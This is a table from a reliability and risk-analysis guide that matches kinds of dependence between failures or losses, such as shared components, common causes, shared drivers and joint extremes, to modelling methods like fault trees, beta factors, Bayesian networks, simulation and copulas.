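| Several failures must coincide, and they share a known component | A fault tree with that component as its own event |
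| Similar backups may share causes that nobody has listed | A beta factor, or alpha factors if losing only some of the backups matters |
| One driver makes several steps more or less likely | A separate calculation for each state of the driver, or a Bayesian network if there are several drivers |
| Several estimates rest on the same uncertain number | A simulation that draws the number once per run |
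| Losses vary in size and the limit concerns a bad year | The square-root formula with low, medium and high correlations |
| The same, but the decision depends on joint extremes | Shared scenarios, or several copulas with different tail dependence |
| The limit lies within the possible range and nobody can estimate the link | The upper bound, or a design that removes the link |
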